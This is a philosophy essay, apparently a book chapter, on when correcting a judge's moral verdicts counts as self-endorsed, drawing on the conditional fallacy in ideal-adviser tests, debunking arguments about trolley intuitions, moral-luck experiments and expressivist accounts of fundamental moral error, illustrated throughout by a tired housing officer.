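At half past five, the officer has just given the couple 11. She knows she is tired, and she believes a family's place in the queue shouldn't depend on the time of day. By her own standards, she ought to read the file again before she goes home.

Now imagine that she is rested, has read the file carefully and has given it 15. She sees no reason to read it again, so she would not accept "I should recheck that score". The test therefore wrongly implies that rechecking is not endorsed.

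Each of the four conditions in the test causes the same trouble:

| Condition | What the real officer ought to do | Why the corrected officer wouldn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | Reread the files she scored when tired | She scored none of them when tired |
| Attentive | Check whether she skipped a page | She skipped none |
| Informed | Ask a colleague about the grandmother's building | She already knows that it is unsafe |
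| Consistent | Search her rankings for loops | They contain none |

Suikkanen discusses a similar case, in which Rick lies, cheats and steals but wants to become a better person. He sees a poster for a course that would help him, and it seems clear that he ought to go. But if we look for his duties in a world where everybody has already learned to be good, we won't find a duty to take the course, because nobody there needs it.

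An action can also pass the test even though the real judge ought not to take it. A rested officer might score an ordinary file by eye in five minutes and be right to trust the result. If the tired officer did the same, she would make more mistakes than if she filled in the score sheet line by line.

So the test is fairly reliable for verdicts about the families but unreliable for verdicts about how carefully the officer should work. This matters because most practical ways of removing slips, such as rereading, sleeping on a decision or getting a second opinion, are ones only an imperfect judge needs. Some moral verdicts also depend on the judge's faults. If the officer has been needlessly rude to an applicant, she ought to apologise, but a better version of her would have nothing to apologise for.

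### When the question changes the answer

A manager can go through the file with the officer instead of imagining her answer, but the conversation itself may affect what she is willing to accept.

Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, uses cases of this kind against a view of Kate Manne's. Manne holds that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun's Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she sees nobody for a long time, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She is lonely now, and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to ring her friend. But after talking with an ideal adviser, she would have had enough company and would not want to ring anyone. Another character, Mrs. Prideful, loses all her ordinary desires when she meets someone far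 more rational than she is. When she is hungry she has a reason to eat, but she would lose her appetite as soon as the adviser began to speak.

These people are odd, but the housing officer could easily have a milder form of the problem. Suppose she would readily raise the couple's score if she noticed for herself how tired she had been. When her manager asks whether tiredness affected the score, she takes it as an accusation and defends the 11. She refuses because she dislikes being accused, so her refusal is little evidence of whether her standards support the change. A colleague who is anxious to please might accept every correction for an equally bad reason. People will even defend answers they never gave, as the rigged survey on moral questions showed. The manager can avoid some of this by returning the file to the officer's pile without comment. Her second score then shows what she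 thinks of the couple's need, without anyone asking her to admit anything.

Manne's own remedy is to consider shorter conversations. A man wants gin and doesn't know that his glass contains petrol. He has a reason to find out what is in it, but after a full conversation with a well-informed adviser he would already know, so he would have no wish to find out. Manne replies that the adviser could stop after telling him only that the drink isn't what he thinks it is, and he would then want to investigate. Hyun accepts this answer for the man with the glass, but it doesn't help Ms. Introvert or Mrs. Prideful, because the first few words are enough to change what they want.

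### Repairing the test

The best-known repair comes from Michael Smith, who distinguishes an ideal self who sets an example from one who gives advice. Alma's ideal self would shake hands in her own match, but she would not want the real Alma, who is about to lose her temper, to try it. A rested officer has nothing of her own to recheck, but if she considered the real officer's situation at half past five, she would want that officer to reread the file. The advice version handles the original case and keeps the test tied to the judge. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that this kind of adviser is so tied to the real person's psychology that it can yield only reasons connected with that person's own motives. That is an advantage if we want to know what the officer's own standards support, though some philosophers may see it as a limitation.

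A further difficulty arises if the adviser is fully informed as well as rested, because she then knows whether the 11 was a mistake. If it was, she would tell the officer to write 15, and if it was right, she would tell her to go home. She would never advise the officer to *recheck*, which makes sense only for someone who doesn't know whether the number is right.

We can avoid this by removing only the defect we are worried about. If we suspect tiredness, we imagine an adviser who is rested but knows only what the officer knows about the file's contents, when she scored it, and how often late scores go wrong. Suppose a late score is badly wrong one time in five and rereading a file takes six minutes. The adviser would probably tell her to reread it. This version of the test also doesn't require us to imagine a judge who knows everything. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that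 such a judge is impossible, because people can't rationally deliberate about an action they have already predicted, and an omniscient person would have predicted all of her own actions.

The drawback is that each test checks for only one defect. Even if the officer's score would be the same without her tiredness, it may still reflect a missing fact or her prejudice against the one estate. We also have to name the defect before we look at the verdict, as with any appeal to tiredness.

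We could also stop imagining a corrected judge and ask what the judge could work out as she is now. Bernard Williams tied people's reasons to conclusions they could reach by sound deliberation from the motives they already have. Without appealing to a better version of herself, the officer can think at half past five, "I'm tired, I make mistakes when I'm tired, and this family's place matters, so I'll read it again."

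But she may be too tired to think of it. Southwood discusses Susan Wolf's example of a woman attacked on a dark street, who would have screamed if she had chosen to but is too frightened to choose. She is not able to scream, because the terror that stops her is part of her real situation. Similarly, the officer may be unable to think about rereading the file now, even if she would conclude that she should reread it if she thought about it. If we count only the reasoning that she can manage at half past five, the most exhausted officers, who most need to check their work, have no endorsed reason to do so. If we count any reasoning that her standards and beliefs support, whether or not she can manage it, we get the right result. But then we have returned to our original definition of a self-endorsed correction, which depends on what her standards support and not on what she could do.

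### Asking her on Monday morning

It is often simpler to ask the real officer in advance. On Monday morning, when she is rested, she can decide whether to reread any file she scores after five o'clock. If she usually scores ten files that late and gets two of them badly wrong, she has to choose between an hour of her time and two families' proper places in the queue. She is deciding for herself, so we don't have to imagine a corrected version of her. People make such decisions all the time, and Southwood mentions deciding to take ibuprofen after drinking too much on Saturday night.

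A good policy uses a trigger that a tired person can recognise. "Reread when your judgment is impaired" is a bad policy because impaired judges may not notice that they are impaired. A trigger based on the time of day is more reliable.

Policies made in advance can also be too lenient. If the officer knows that she never rereads files on Fridays, she might leave Fridays out of the policy, although by her standards the families in Friday's pile matter as much as any others. Southwood calls this kind of mistake the concessional fallacy, in which a theory gives the wrong answer because it makes too much allowance for people's actual faults.

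He offers a useful way to limit it, which is to separate what people won't do as things stand from what they wouldn't do *even if they had decided to do it*. If the officer skips the rereading on Fridays only because she has never resolved to do it, her record is no reason to leave Fridays out. If she has to leave because the building closes at half past five, a resolution wouldn't help, and she needs another arrangement, such as rereading Friday's files on Monday.

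### Rules that perfect people wouldn't need

The conditional fallacy also arises when we ask what rules a group would accept. Contractualists hold that morality, or part of it, depends on what people would agree to in some special situation. On Southwood's version, an act is wrong if it breaks a code we would all agree to live by if we were perfectly rational in discussing things with one another.

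Suikkanen objects that perfectly rational people never settle disagreements by force, and everybody in the imagined group would know this. They would have no use for a rule against coercion, and since every extra rule takes some effort to learn and teach, they would leave it out. The theory would then fail to forbid coercion among people like us.

Southwood replies that a rule could make people less likely ever to be tempted to use force. He adds that rules also express what a group values, so a rule against torture may be important even where torture is very unlikely. Suikkanen then asks whose values the rule would express. If they are ours, what is wrong depends on what we happen to care about. If they belong to our ideal selves, we can't tell what those selves would want to express without relying on our own moral commitments.

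Southwood thinks there is a simpler case against his theory. Ideal people would probably agree to settle every disagreement by long, well-reasoned discussion with everyone affected. Real people often don't have the time, and if they tried it, the loudest person might well win. A council that asked what rules perfect housing officers would adopt could end up with no rule about late files, and with a rule that officers must discuss each ranking until they all agree, even when the flat has to be allocated by Friday.

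Smith's repair is harder to apply here. An ideal self can want the real Alma to cool off, but ideal people can't *agree* on our behalf, because only we can decide what rules we will live by. Southwood suggests they could instead make a conditional decision about how they themselves would live if they had our faults and circumstances. This proposal risks the concessional fallacy. If affluent people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, and hardly anybody does, ideal people planning for our situation might settle on a smaller share. Southwood again replies that they should expect a rule to fail only if people wouldn't follow it even after agreeing to it.

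Suikkanen prefers to include people's faults in the comparison. He would compare whole moral codes, including the parts about bringing up children and correcting adults who never learned the rest. Perfect moral education would be too burdensome, so even under the best code some people would turn out like Rick, and the code would give them a duty to improve. The council would similarly imagine an office whose staff get tired as often as its own do, and compare what happens to the families with and without a rule about rereading. Because the imagined staff are no better than the council's own, the result applies to both.

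### Whether a better wording would help

Phrasing the original test more carefully probably won't be enough. To see why, we can write *p* for "the officer ought to reread the file", *a* for "she is rested" and *b* for "she accepts that she ought to reread it". If we treat the test as a definition, *p* is true exactly when *b* would be true if *a* were.

1. A definition holds in the supposed situation as well as in the actual one.
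2. In the supposed situation she is already rested, so supposing her rested changes nothing. There, *p* is true exactly when *b* is true.
3. In the actual situation, *p* is true exactly when *b* is true in the supposed one.
4. So *p* is true in the actual situation exactly when it is true in the supposed one.

This would mean that a night's sleep can never affect whether she ought to reread the file, but it can. Replacing "rested" with "fully alert" or "at her best" would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on what the letters stand for. Every definition of this form fails if meeting the condition can change whether the thing defined is true.

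Smith's repair avoids the fallacy because his adviser gives an opinion about the officer in the *actual* situation, whereas step 2 concerns what the rested officer thinks about herself. These are different opinions, so the steps no longer connect. David Lewis tried to fix conditional definitions in general by requiring that certain underlying causes stay the same in the supposed situation. Applied loosely to the officer, this would mean imagining her rested but still responsible for a score that she gave when tired. Crispin Wright limited the definition to cases in which the condition already holds. Our test would then cover a rested officer but not a tired one, whose verdicts are the ones we want to correct. *dispositions and counterfactual* recommends Bonevac, Dever and Sosa's *The conditional fallacy* for a thorough discussion.

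Another response is to stop using the test as a definition. Shope, in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, objects to two definitions of rational desires mainly because they rely on what people would want in hypothetical conditions. He allows that we might properly call a desire rational if it manifests rationality, but he finds this unilluminating and looks for an approach without such conditionals. This plain kind of definition is more useful for moral corrections, because we can find out a judge's standards in other ways, such as fitting principles to her settled verdicts. What she would accept if rested is then one piece of evidence among others, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without defining it.

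### Before, afterwards or in imagination

This leaves three ways to gather evidence of endorsement:

| When we ask | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "Will you reread files you score after five?" | She can't foresee every case |
| Afterwards | "Here are both scores. Which do you stand by?" | The flat may already be gone, or her views may have changed |
| In imagination | "What would she say if she were rested?" | Somebody has to guess, and may commit the conditional fallacy |

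When the three disagree, the reasons behind the answers matter more than when each was given. Suppose the officer approves the rereading policy on Monday and calls it a waste of time on Friday. If she has found that her late scores hardly ever change on rereading, she has learned that the policy does less than she assumed on Monday, and she can reasonably drop it. If she just wants to go home, the policy still applies, because she made it for moments like this. An imagined answer is most useful when nobody can reach the judge in time, as with the surgeon at three in the morning, and we should check it against the judge's real answer later.

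### When the correction changes the standards

A test that avoids the conditional fallacy still faces another problem, because some improvements to a judge change what she cares about. Velleman (1988) discusses Richard Brandt's proposal to define "good" as "rational to desire". For Brandt, a person's rational desires are those she would have after a treatment that exposes her to information, provided the effects come from the information's content.

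Suppose the housing officer spent a winter week in each of the forty homes. She might come back giving more points for damp, because she now knows what it does to a baby's breathing. She might decide that waiting is itself a harm and that time in the queue should count. Or she might have seen so much misery that only the very worst cases still move her. In each case she would be better informed and would probably endorse her new scores, so she would pass the usual test. But only the change about damp is clearly a better application of the standards she started with.

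In the 1990s, Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised similar worries about theories that define a person's good by what she would want if she were fully informed. Rosati argued that full information could change someone so much that her present self would have no reason to defer to the person she would become. Sobel pointed out that people can learn some things only by living through them, and that living one life can distort how they experience another. The officer might give more weight to overcrowding if she began with the most crowded home than if she ended with it. This resembles the order effects in the trolley experiments, but the effect could last the rest of her career, and she would have no rested morning on which to notice it. Joe Carlsmith has since argued that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that it is unclear what would make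 any one result authoritative.

Rest and attention rarely cause this problem. The officer is rested on most mornings, so we already know what she accepts in that state. Information and consistency can take her much further from her present views, so the test is safer if we require less of them. She should know the facts she would count as relevant to a particular file and resolve the conflicts that affect it. She doesn't need to know everything or make all her values fit together.

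For larger changes, we can ask her before the visits which kinds she would welcome. She might want to learn how damp affects babies but not want to get used to seeing it. Afterwards, we can show her those answers and her old scores, and ask what persuaded her to change the scores. If her earlier standards support each step, the correction is self-endorsed even if she could not have predicted the result.

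This requirement excludes some changes that she and many others would later be glad of. Before the war, Wilfred Owen might not have agreed to give up the idea that dying for one's country is sweet. A realist can say that he was right to give it up, and others can admire him for it, without calling it a correction by the standards he enlisted with. If we relied only on later approval, we would also have to accept changes that nobody should admire. The officer's manager could spend the winter arguing for waiting time while keeping every opposing argument from her, and in the spring she might sincerely thank him for correcting her.

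## Where correcting slips ends and debunking intuitions begins

The manager could also try to change the officer's scores by telling her what causes them. Suppose he has gone through a year of her files and found two patterns. She gives a family fewer points when she has just read a sadder file, and about two points more when she has met the family in person. He asks her to discount both effects, and his two arguments have the same shape:

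1. Your verdict moved with a certain factor.
2. That factor is irrelevant.
3. So you should discount its effect.

She accepts the argument about the sadder file at once, because she never thought a family needed a flat less because a sadder file lay above theirs. She resists the argument about meetings, because in one family's kitchen she smelled the mould and heard the baby cough, and she thinks this taught her something about their need. Her manager may be right that she just grows fond of people she has met, but he still has to persuade her of that.

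A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a moral belief loses its support because of what causes it. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, point out that such an argument shows at most that the person holds the belief for bad reasons and should withhold judgment until she finds better ones, not that the belief is false. The officer could replace the 11 she gave when tired with a 15, but someone who accepts a debunking argument may have nothing to replace the belief she gives up.

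### Greene and Singer on the footbridge

The best-known recent debunking argument also concerns closeness. Most people accept turning the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it.

Greene thinks the verdict against pushing comes from quick, emotional processes, a theory that the experiments on tired and distracted people tested. He calls such verdicts "characteristically deontological" because deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. To support the theory, his team compared people's brain activity as they considered "impersonal" dilemmas and "personal" ones, in which someone starts a new threat that seriously injures a particular person.

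Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out the moral argument that Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer build on this theory:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal.
2. Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this processing responds to morally irrelevant factors.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

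Singer supports the second step with an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could kill only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or using a stone, so we developed strong reactions to that kind of violence. He says it makes no moral difference whether a killer used a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

### The premise that does the work

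Berker thinks the brain scans support something like Greene's theory, though other evidence for it, such as how long people took to answer, did not hold up. He objects that the scans add nothing to the moral argument, which would be just as convincing without the word "emotional", or if a single brain system produced both kinds of verdict. The argument depends on the claim that personal factors are irrelevant, which is a moral judgment that brain scans cannot establish. Greene and Singer admit that they need a moral premise.

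He also rejects three shortcuts that would avoid the premise. We can't dismiss a verdict just because emotion produced it, since many philosophers think emotions help us notice what matters. We can't dismiss it just because it came from a quick rule of thumb, either. Psychologists can call such rules unreliable for probability because they know the right answers, but in ethics people disagree about the right answers. Nor can we dismiss deontological intuitions as products of evolution, since evolution presumably shaped consequentialist intuitions too.

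A deontologist can also reverse the argument and say that consequentialist verdicts ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the one man and the five are separate people, so the five's gain does not make up for his loss. That brings back the old dispute between the two theories.

Berker's doubts about the first step matter just as much for slips. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. You can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it. By Greene's criteria this is a personal dilemma, so those criteria can't be what makes people condemn the push on the footbridge. Greene conceded that his criteria don't work. Berker thinks every reasonable philosopher agrees that it makes no moral difference in itself whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance.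 Deontologists accept this and deny that anything so crude causes their judgments.

The officer gave the same kind of reply about the kitchen. She could agree that friendship with a family is irrelevant and still deny that it had added the two points.

### A proposed boundary

A correction removes a slip if the judge already considers the factor irrelevant, and it debunks an intuition if someone first has to argue that the factor is irrelevant. If the factor is lasting, such as a prejudice, the judge removes an inconsistency rather than a slip, but the same condition applies. A debunking argument may still be good. Singer may be right about closeness, and people who come to agree with him may judge better for it. But until they agree, he is asking them to adopt a view, unlike the manager who mentions the sadder file.

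Some arguments that philosophers call debunking count as corrections. Kumar and May's example is racial bias. Many people associate African American faces with unpleasant words more readily than white faces, and researchers may one day show that these associations affect judgments of how much blame a defendant deserves. A juror who learned that such associations had affected her own judgment would not normally need an argument that race is irrelevant to blame.

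Berker's objection to the first step adds the condition that the irrelevant factor really did affect the verdict. An experimenter can change the order of two files without changing any fact about the families, but varying closeness alone is much harder. In one later experiment by Greene's team, people who couldn't quite believe that killing one man was certain to save the five were more likely to condemn killing him. As Berker says, some participants were in effect judging a different story.

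### Three principles, and the people who disowned them

To apply the boundary we need to know what people treat as irrelevant. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave 332 people on the web a series of stories in which someone causes or allows harm. The stories included 18 pairs that differed in one respect, so that each pair tested one of three principles:

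- **Action:** it is worse to cause harm than to let the same harm happen.
- **Contact:** it is worse to harm someone by touching him than without touching him.
- **Intention:** it is worse to use harm as a means than to foresee it as a side effect. (This is the principle of double effect, which the moral grammarians count as part of our competence.)

In one story Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a boxcar, and in another Evan pulls a lever that drops the man into its path. In a third, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. People rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts.

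The researchers then showed people pairs of stories side by side, reminded them which act they had judged more acceptable, and asked them why. They sorted 526 explanations into categories that could overlap.

| Explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that could account for the verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Was unsure how to justify the verdicts | 5% | 4% | 22% |
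| Denied that there was any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed a mistake, or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Hardly anyone rejected the action principle. A critic would have to argue to persuade these people that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, and by our boundary that would be debunking.

Contact is the factor closest to Greene's and Singer's target, and people disowned it more often. One participant wrote "I guess I was fooled", because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this was now hard to justify. For her, discounting contact is a self-endorsed correction. The 32% who claimed a mistake or added facts may include others like her. Cushman and colleagues suspect that some of them made up their explanations, because people gave such explanations nearly twice as often after judging contact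 and intention pairs as after action pairs. Slips of the mouse should be equally common in all three.

But most explanations of the contact verdicts named a difference that fitted them, nearly always contact itself. An explanation only had to name such a difference to count as adequate, so we don't know how many of these people would defend contact as morally relevant if pressed. Still, whether the same argument corrects a slip or debunks an intuition depends here on the reader rather than on the factor.

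The intention principle is harder to classify, because people who can't state a principle can't endorse or reject it until someone explains it to them. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) also describes a gap between the verdicts people give on this principle and the reasons they can offer.

These ratings also show that someone can correct a verdict by her own standards without becoming a utilitarian. On average, people rated Evan's lever 1.07 points more acceptable than Frank's push, and Dennis's lever 0.50 points more acceptable than Evan's. Someone with these ratings who decides that contact is irrelevant must treat Frank and Evan alike. She can raise her rating of Frank, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between him and Dennis, or lower her rating of Evan, which closes none of it. Either way, she still thinks Dennis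 did better than both, because he did not use the man as a means.

A principle that people endorse can also have origins that make it look suspect. Cushman and Young (2011) report that the distinctions behind the action and intention principles affect how people represent nonmoral events, and seem to influence moral verdicts in this way. A critic might say that we condemn killing more than letting die only because we see actions as causes more readily than we do omissions. Someone who holds the action principle could accept this explanation and reply that causing a death is what she objects to.

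### Anna, Beth and the bath

The influence of an act's outcome on moral judgment is harder to classify, as a slip or as an intuition to debunk, than the influence of the act's order in a list or the use of someone's hands. In one story from *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019), Anna leaves her two-year-old standing beside a full bath while she answers the phone, and returns after five minutes to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. Many philosophers have assumed that people blame Anna more, although she had no more control over the outcome than Beth did.

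People who read only one of the stories judged Anna more harshly. The effect size (*d*) was 0.44 for how wrong the act was, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. When other people read both stories, 89% rated the two acts as equally wrong and 87% gave the two women equal blame, but only 64% gave them equal punishment. For a second story, about toymakers who don't test their paint for lead, the figures were 89%, 83% and 55%. In that study, 83% also agreed with the general statement that two people who differ only by chance are equally blameworthy.

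This suggests that blaming Anna more is a slip for most people, because they treat luck as irrelevant to blame as soon as they notice that luck is the only difference. But the comparison might have pushed them to be consistent, since everybody read both stories together and rated the two women one after the other. A difference can also disappear in a comparison without having been a slip. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two choices together, the total harm affected their approval, but whether someone did the harm or allowed it did not. Yet Cushman's participants found the difference between doing and allowing the easiest to state, and they disowned it least. We therefore need people's answers to the general question as well as their verdicts on the cases.

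Kneer and Machery also looked at why the outcome affected people's judgments. On average, people who read only about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59%, and people who read only about the happy ending put it at 47%. Those who read about the drowning were also more inclined to say that the mother should have seen it coming. In the toymaker study, these two differences were enough to explain the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness and blame.

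Learning what happened can be a good reason to revise an estimate of risk. Suppose I think the chance that a toddler left like this climbs into the bath is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a hundred. My estimate of the risk is 5.5%. It should rise to about 9.2% if I hear of an accident and fall to about 5.3% if I hear that the child was safe. The philosopher Brian Hedden called a paper on such judgments *Hindsight bias is not a bias*. But as Kneer and Machery point out, both criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of the act. Someone who accepts that definition can raise her estimate of the danger and still think that Anna and Beth, who had the same information, were equally careless.

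In the psychologist Fiery Cushman's model, judgments of blame and punishment depend directly on the harm someone causes, as well as on what the person knew and intended. On this view, those who blame Anna more are using their moral competence without interference. Nobes et al. (2023) note that most studies in this field report direct effects of both intention and outcome, but that most of them also left out negligence, which seems to explain the effect of outcome on blame in Kneer and Machery's data.

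Punishment is different, because between a third and a half of the people who compared the cases still punished the unlucky person more, and in the toymaker study part of the effect remained after the researchers allowed for risk and negligence. Some of these people probably think that punishment should fit the harm done. Matthew Talbert disagrees, holding that neither the outcome of a choice nor the fact that the choice produced it affects how blameworthy a person is, and other philosophers defend similar views by appealing to control or fairness. If such an argument persuades a magistrate who believes in punishing by results, it changes her standard.

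Someone could object that a tidy comparison shows people's theories, while their real standards appear in how they blame a neighbour whose child has drowned, since in ordinary life we rarely meet a parent who acted the same way and whose child survived. But a steady influence on someone's verdicts, like the officer's penalty against one estate, is one of her standards only if she accepts it, and most of these people did not accept luck as a ground for blame.

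For them, a method that reduced the effect of hindsight would be a correction. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* tested three such methods, found some promising, and recommended that criminal courts consider them.

### Large influences and bad ones

Some debunkers target far more than one intuition. Richard Joyce argues that evolution gave us moral beliefs because they were useful, not because they were true, and that we therefore have no grounds for any of them. Daniel Kelly argues against all moral beliefs that rest on disgust, an emotion that evolved to protect us from disease and errs on the side of caution.

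Kumar and May think such sweeping arguments face a dilemma. To undermine a belief, a debunker must find a clearly bad influence that is the belief's main basis. But clearly bad influences, such as the order of the cases, tend to have small effects, while those with large effects, such as emotion, are not clearly bad. *Defending Moral Judgment* makes the same argument and counts passing emotions among the influences that debunkers have cited.

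Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that moral intuitions are distorted by framing effects, meaning that they shift with the order and wording of cases. He concluded that they are too unreliable to justify a belief unless something else confirms them. Kumar and May reply that in most of the studies he cites, the average answer stayed on the same side of the scale when the order or wording changed. They also doubt that anyone could confirm a moral intuition without relying on other moral intuitions, since Sinnott-Armstrong himself says that moral reasoning can't start without them.

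Demaree-Cotton replied that, by her estimate, about 80% of verdicts survive a change of frame, which she thinks makes intuitions reliable enough. If the other 20% depend on which of two frames a person happens to see, and one of those frames brings out their considered verdict, they will miss that verdict at least 10% of the time.

One error in ten is a good reason for the officer to reread the file on the couple with the newborn in a different order, which takes six minutes and could decide whether they get 13 or 15. It gives her little reason to abandon the belief that they need a flat. Because she isn't giving up her verdict, she doesn't need to show that the order was its main basis, so the debunker's dilemma doesn't threaten corrections. Rereading also gives her some of the confirmation that Sinnott-Armstrong asks for, though only against framing.

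The philosopher Regina Rini has raised another problem for debunkers. To say that a psychological process fails to track moral truth, a debunker must make a moral judgment about which features matter. That judgment has psychological causes too, so a critic can ask whether those causes track the truth, and answering requires another moral judgment. Berker makes a similar point when he imagines neuroscientists scanning people as they decide which factors are relevant, and then scanning the people who assess those decisions.

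The regress stops early for a self-endorsed correction. The officer claims only that the order of the files is irrelevant by her own standards, and her settled acceptance of that claim is enough to make it true. She should be asked more than once to check that her acceptance is settled, because a view about relevance can also be a slip. Philosophers, for example, endorsed the principle of double effect more often after reading the cases in one order than in another.

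### When the argument becomes the judge's own

A judge may already hold a premise that someone else has to argue for. Suppose Singer's reader insists that pushing a man is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor. Singer asks whether she would think less badly of a poisoner because he never touched his victim, and whether a surgeon who harms a patient by remote control has a better excuse than one who uses her hands. She says no to both. If she now gives up the distinction between pushing and dropping, Singer has shown her an inconsistency, and the correction is self-endorsed even though it took an argument to reach it. If she finds a reason why pushing is special, or if Singer has to rely on a principle she has never accepted, such as "only consequences matter", he is still trying to change her standard.

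Kumar and May recommend this kind of selective argument, which compares two cases that differ only in a feature the judge considers irrelevant. They add that the judge must find the feature's irrelevance more plausible than the verdict it conflicts with. A man who is certain that pushing is worse, and only fairly sure that contact is irrelevant, has as much reason to rethink his view of contact as to rethink his verdict.

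The officer's manager can settle his dispute about the meetings in the same way. Before he shows her any results, he asks whether being fond of a family should earn it points, and she says no. He then has a colleague visit some families she has never met and write down everything a visitor would notice, including the mould and the cough. If the extra two points disappear when she has full notes on every family, they reflected facts about the families, and she was right to give more weight to what she had seen. If she still scores the families she has met two points higher, she has reason by her own standards to remove the difference. She can take two points from those families or add two to the rest. Both give the same list, because she is ranking the families for a handful of flats.

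## Errors that a judge's own standards cannot reveal

If the housing officer finds that she favours families she has met, she can conclude from her own views about fairness that she should stop. Some judges hold no such views that anyone could appeal to.

Suppose a neighbour of Miss Watson's owns eleven people and believes, even when he is rested and calm, that he is entitled to. Over the years he reads the abolitionists' pamphlets, finds out what his overseer does when he is away, and sorts out a few contradictions in his opinions, and he still believes it. A visitor suggests that he spend a month living in the cabins. He would probably come to care about the families there and change his mind, but he refuses because he thinks the month would soften his judgment the way drink does.

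Most people think he would judge better if he gave up this belief. But according to the second part of the shared-core claim, if the judge's own standards don't support a change, at least one metaethical view doesn't count it as an improvement. To test this, we need to know how each metaethical view can account for a fundamental moral error, meaning a mistaken moral belief that would survive every change the judge himself would call an improvement.

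### Egan's argument

Most of the work on this question concerns expressivists, who have the most trouble explaining how a moral judgment could be mistaken. Blackburn offered an explanation in 1998. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. So when he worries that he might be wrong, he worries that he would change his mind if he had more of these qualities. He added that it would be "unpardonably smug" to think himself exempt.

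Egan (2007) argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this explanation works for most moral errors but fails for fundamental ones. Suppose the officer accepts Blackburn's view.

1. A belief is *stable* if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead them to give it up.
2. A fundamental error is a belief that is both stable and mistaken.
3. The officer can think that the slaveholder has made one. She calls his belief mistaken by rejecting it herself, and whether it is stable is just a fact about his psychology.
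4. On Blackburn's account, her own belief is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to give it up.
5. If her belief is stable, no such change exists.
6. So she can know, without examining any of her beliefs, that none of them is a fundamental error, although other people's may be.

Egan concluded that on Blackburn's view "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can", which looks like the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid.

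The argument matters beyond expressivism. A stable belief is one that self-endorsed corrections cannot remove, so Egan is in effect asking whether a judge who had made every such correction could still be wrong.

### One step at a time

Whether the slaveholder's belief is stable depends on when a series of changes must look like improvements to him. Ridge (2015) points out in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that they might have to look like improvements now, when the series is over, or at each stage as it happens. Ridge prefers the last reading, because a believer has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense.

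The slaveholder refuses to live in the cabins, but he prides himself on knowing his business, so he might agree to read a memoir by a man who had escaped from a plantation like his. He might then think it worth asking the people he owns whether the memoir is accurate. After those conversations, he might see a month in the cabins as a sensible way to learn more. He would reject that last step by his current standards, but he would accept each step when he came to it. On Ridge's reading, his belief was never stable, so he wasn't fundamentally mistaken.

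Each change in such a series may be a self-endorsed correction while the series as a whole is not, because the standards by which he approves the last change are no longer the ones he began with. The reading therefore allows changes for the worse as well as for the better, since a kind man could also drift into cruelty by steps that each seemed sensible when he took them.

Self-endorsed corrections may not lead to a single endpoint. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, imagines a hall of possible observers. I might admire one of them, Irene, for her knowledge and sensitivity, but Irene may admire somebody else, whose opinion I should then prefer to hers. This process might end with an observer who sees nothing left to improve, go in a circle, or never stop. If Irene admires two people equally, it might also split and lead to two satisfied observers who disagree.

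### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused what is an improvement with what Blackburn would recognise as one. Blackburn believes that a view is true if no actual improvement would undermine it, including improvements he wouldn't recognise. He might be as blinkered as the slaveholder and reject the experience that would improve him. Then he would be stably wrong too, so nobody has a special exemption from this kind of error.

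Ridge agrees that Egan's wording shifts between the two ideas, but he and Sebastian Köhler think the problem remains. Expressivists explain a moral sentence by describing the state of mind it expresses, so Blackburn must describe the state of mind of someone who says "my view is stable, but it might be mistaken". When the officer calls a change an improvement, she expresses her approval of it. She can compare her approval with the slaveholder's, but when she judges her own view she has only her own approval, and it is hard to see how she could believe that a change she would never approve of might be one she approves of.

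Blackburn also said that if a belief is false, one available improvement is to replace it with the truth. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor objects that this makes the account circular, because it explains error as failing to survive improvement and improvement as getting rid of error.

Another objection is that Blackburn's strategy commits expressivists to a theory within ethics. If "this might be wrong" means "an improved version of me might reject this", then an expressivist seems bound to hold that right and wrong match the verdicts of some ideal observer or adviser. Many people who reject that theory, such as utilitarians who think only consequences matter, might still want to be expressivists.

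Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons suggested that expressivists can do without the troublesome thought because it belongs to metaethics, not everyday moral thinking. But Ridge offers an ordinary remark that comes close to it. Someone has excellent grounds for a belief and doubts that further investigation would overturn it, but still supposes that she might be mistaken. The officer could easily say that about "only need should count".

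### Would and could

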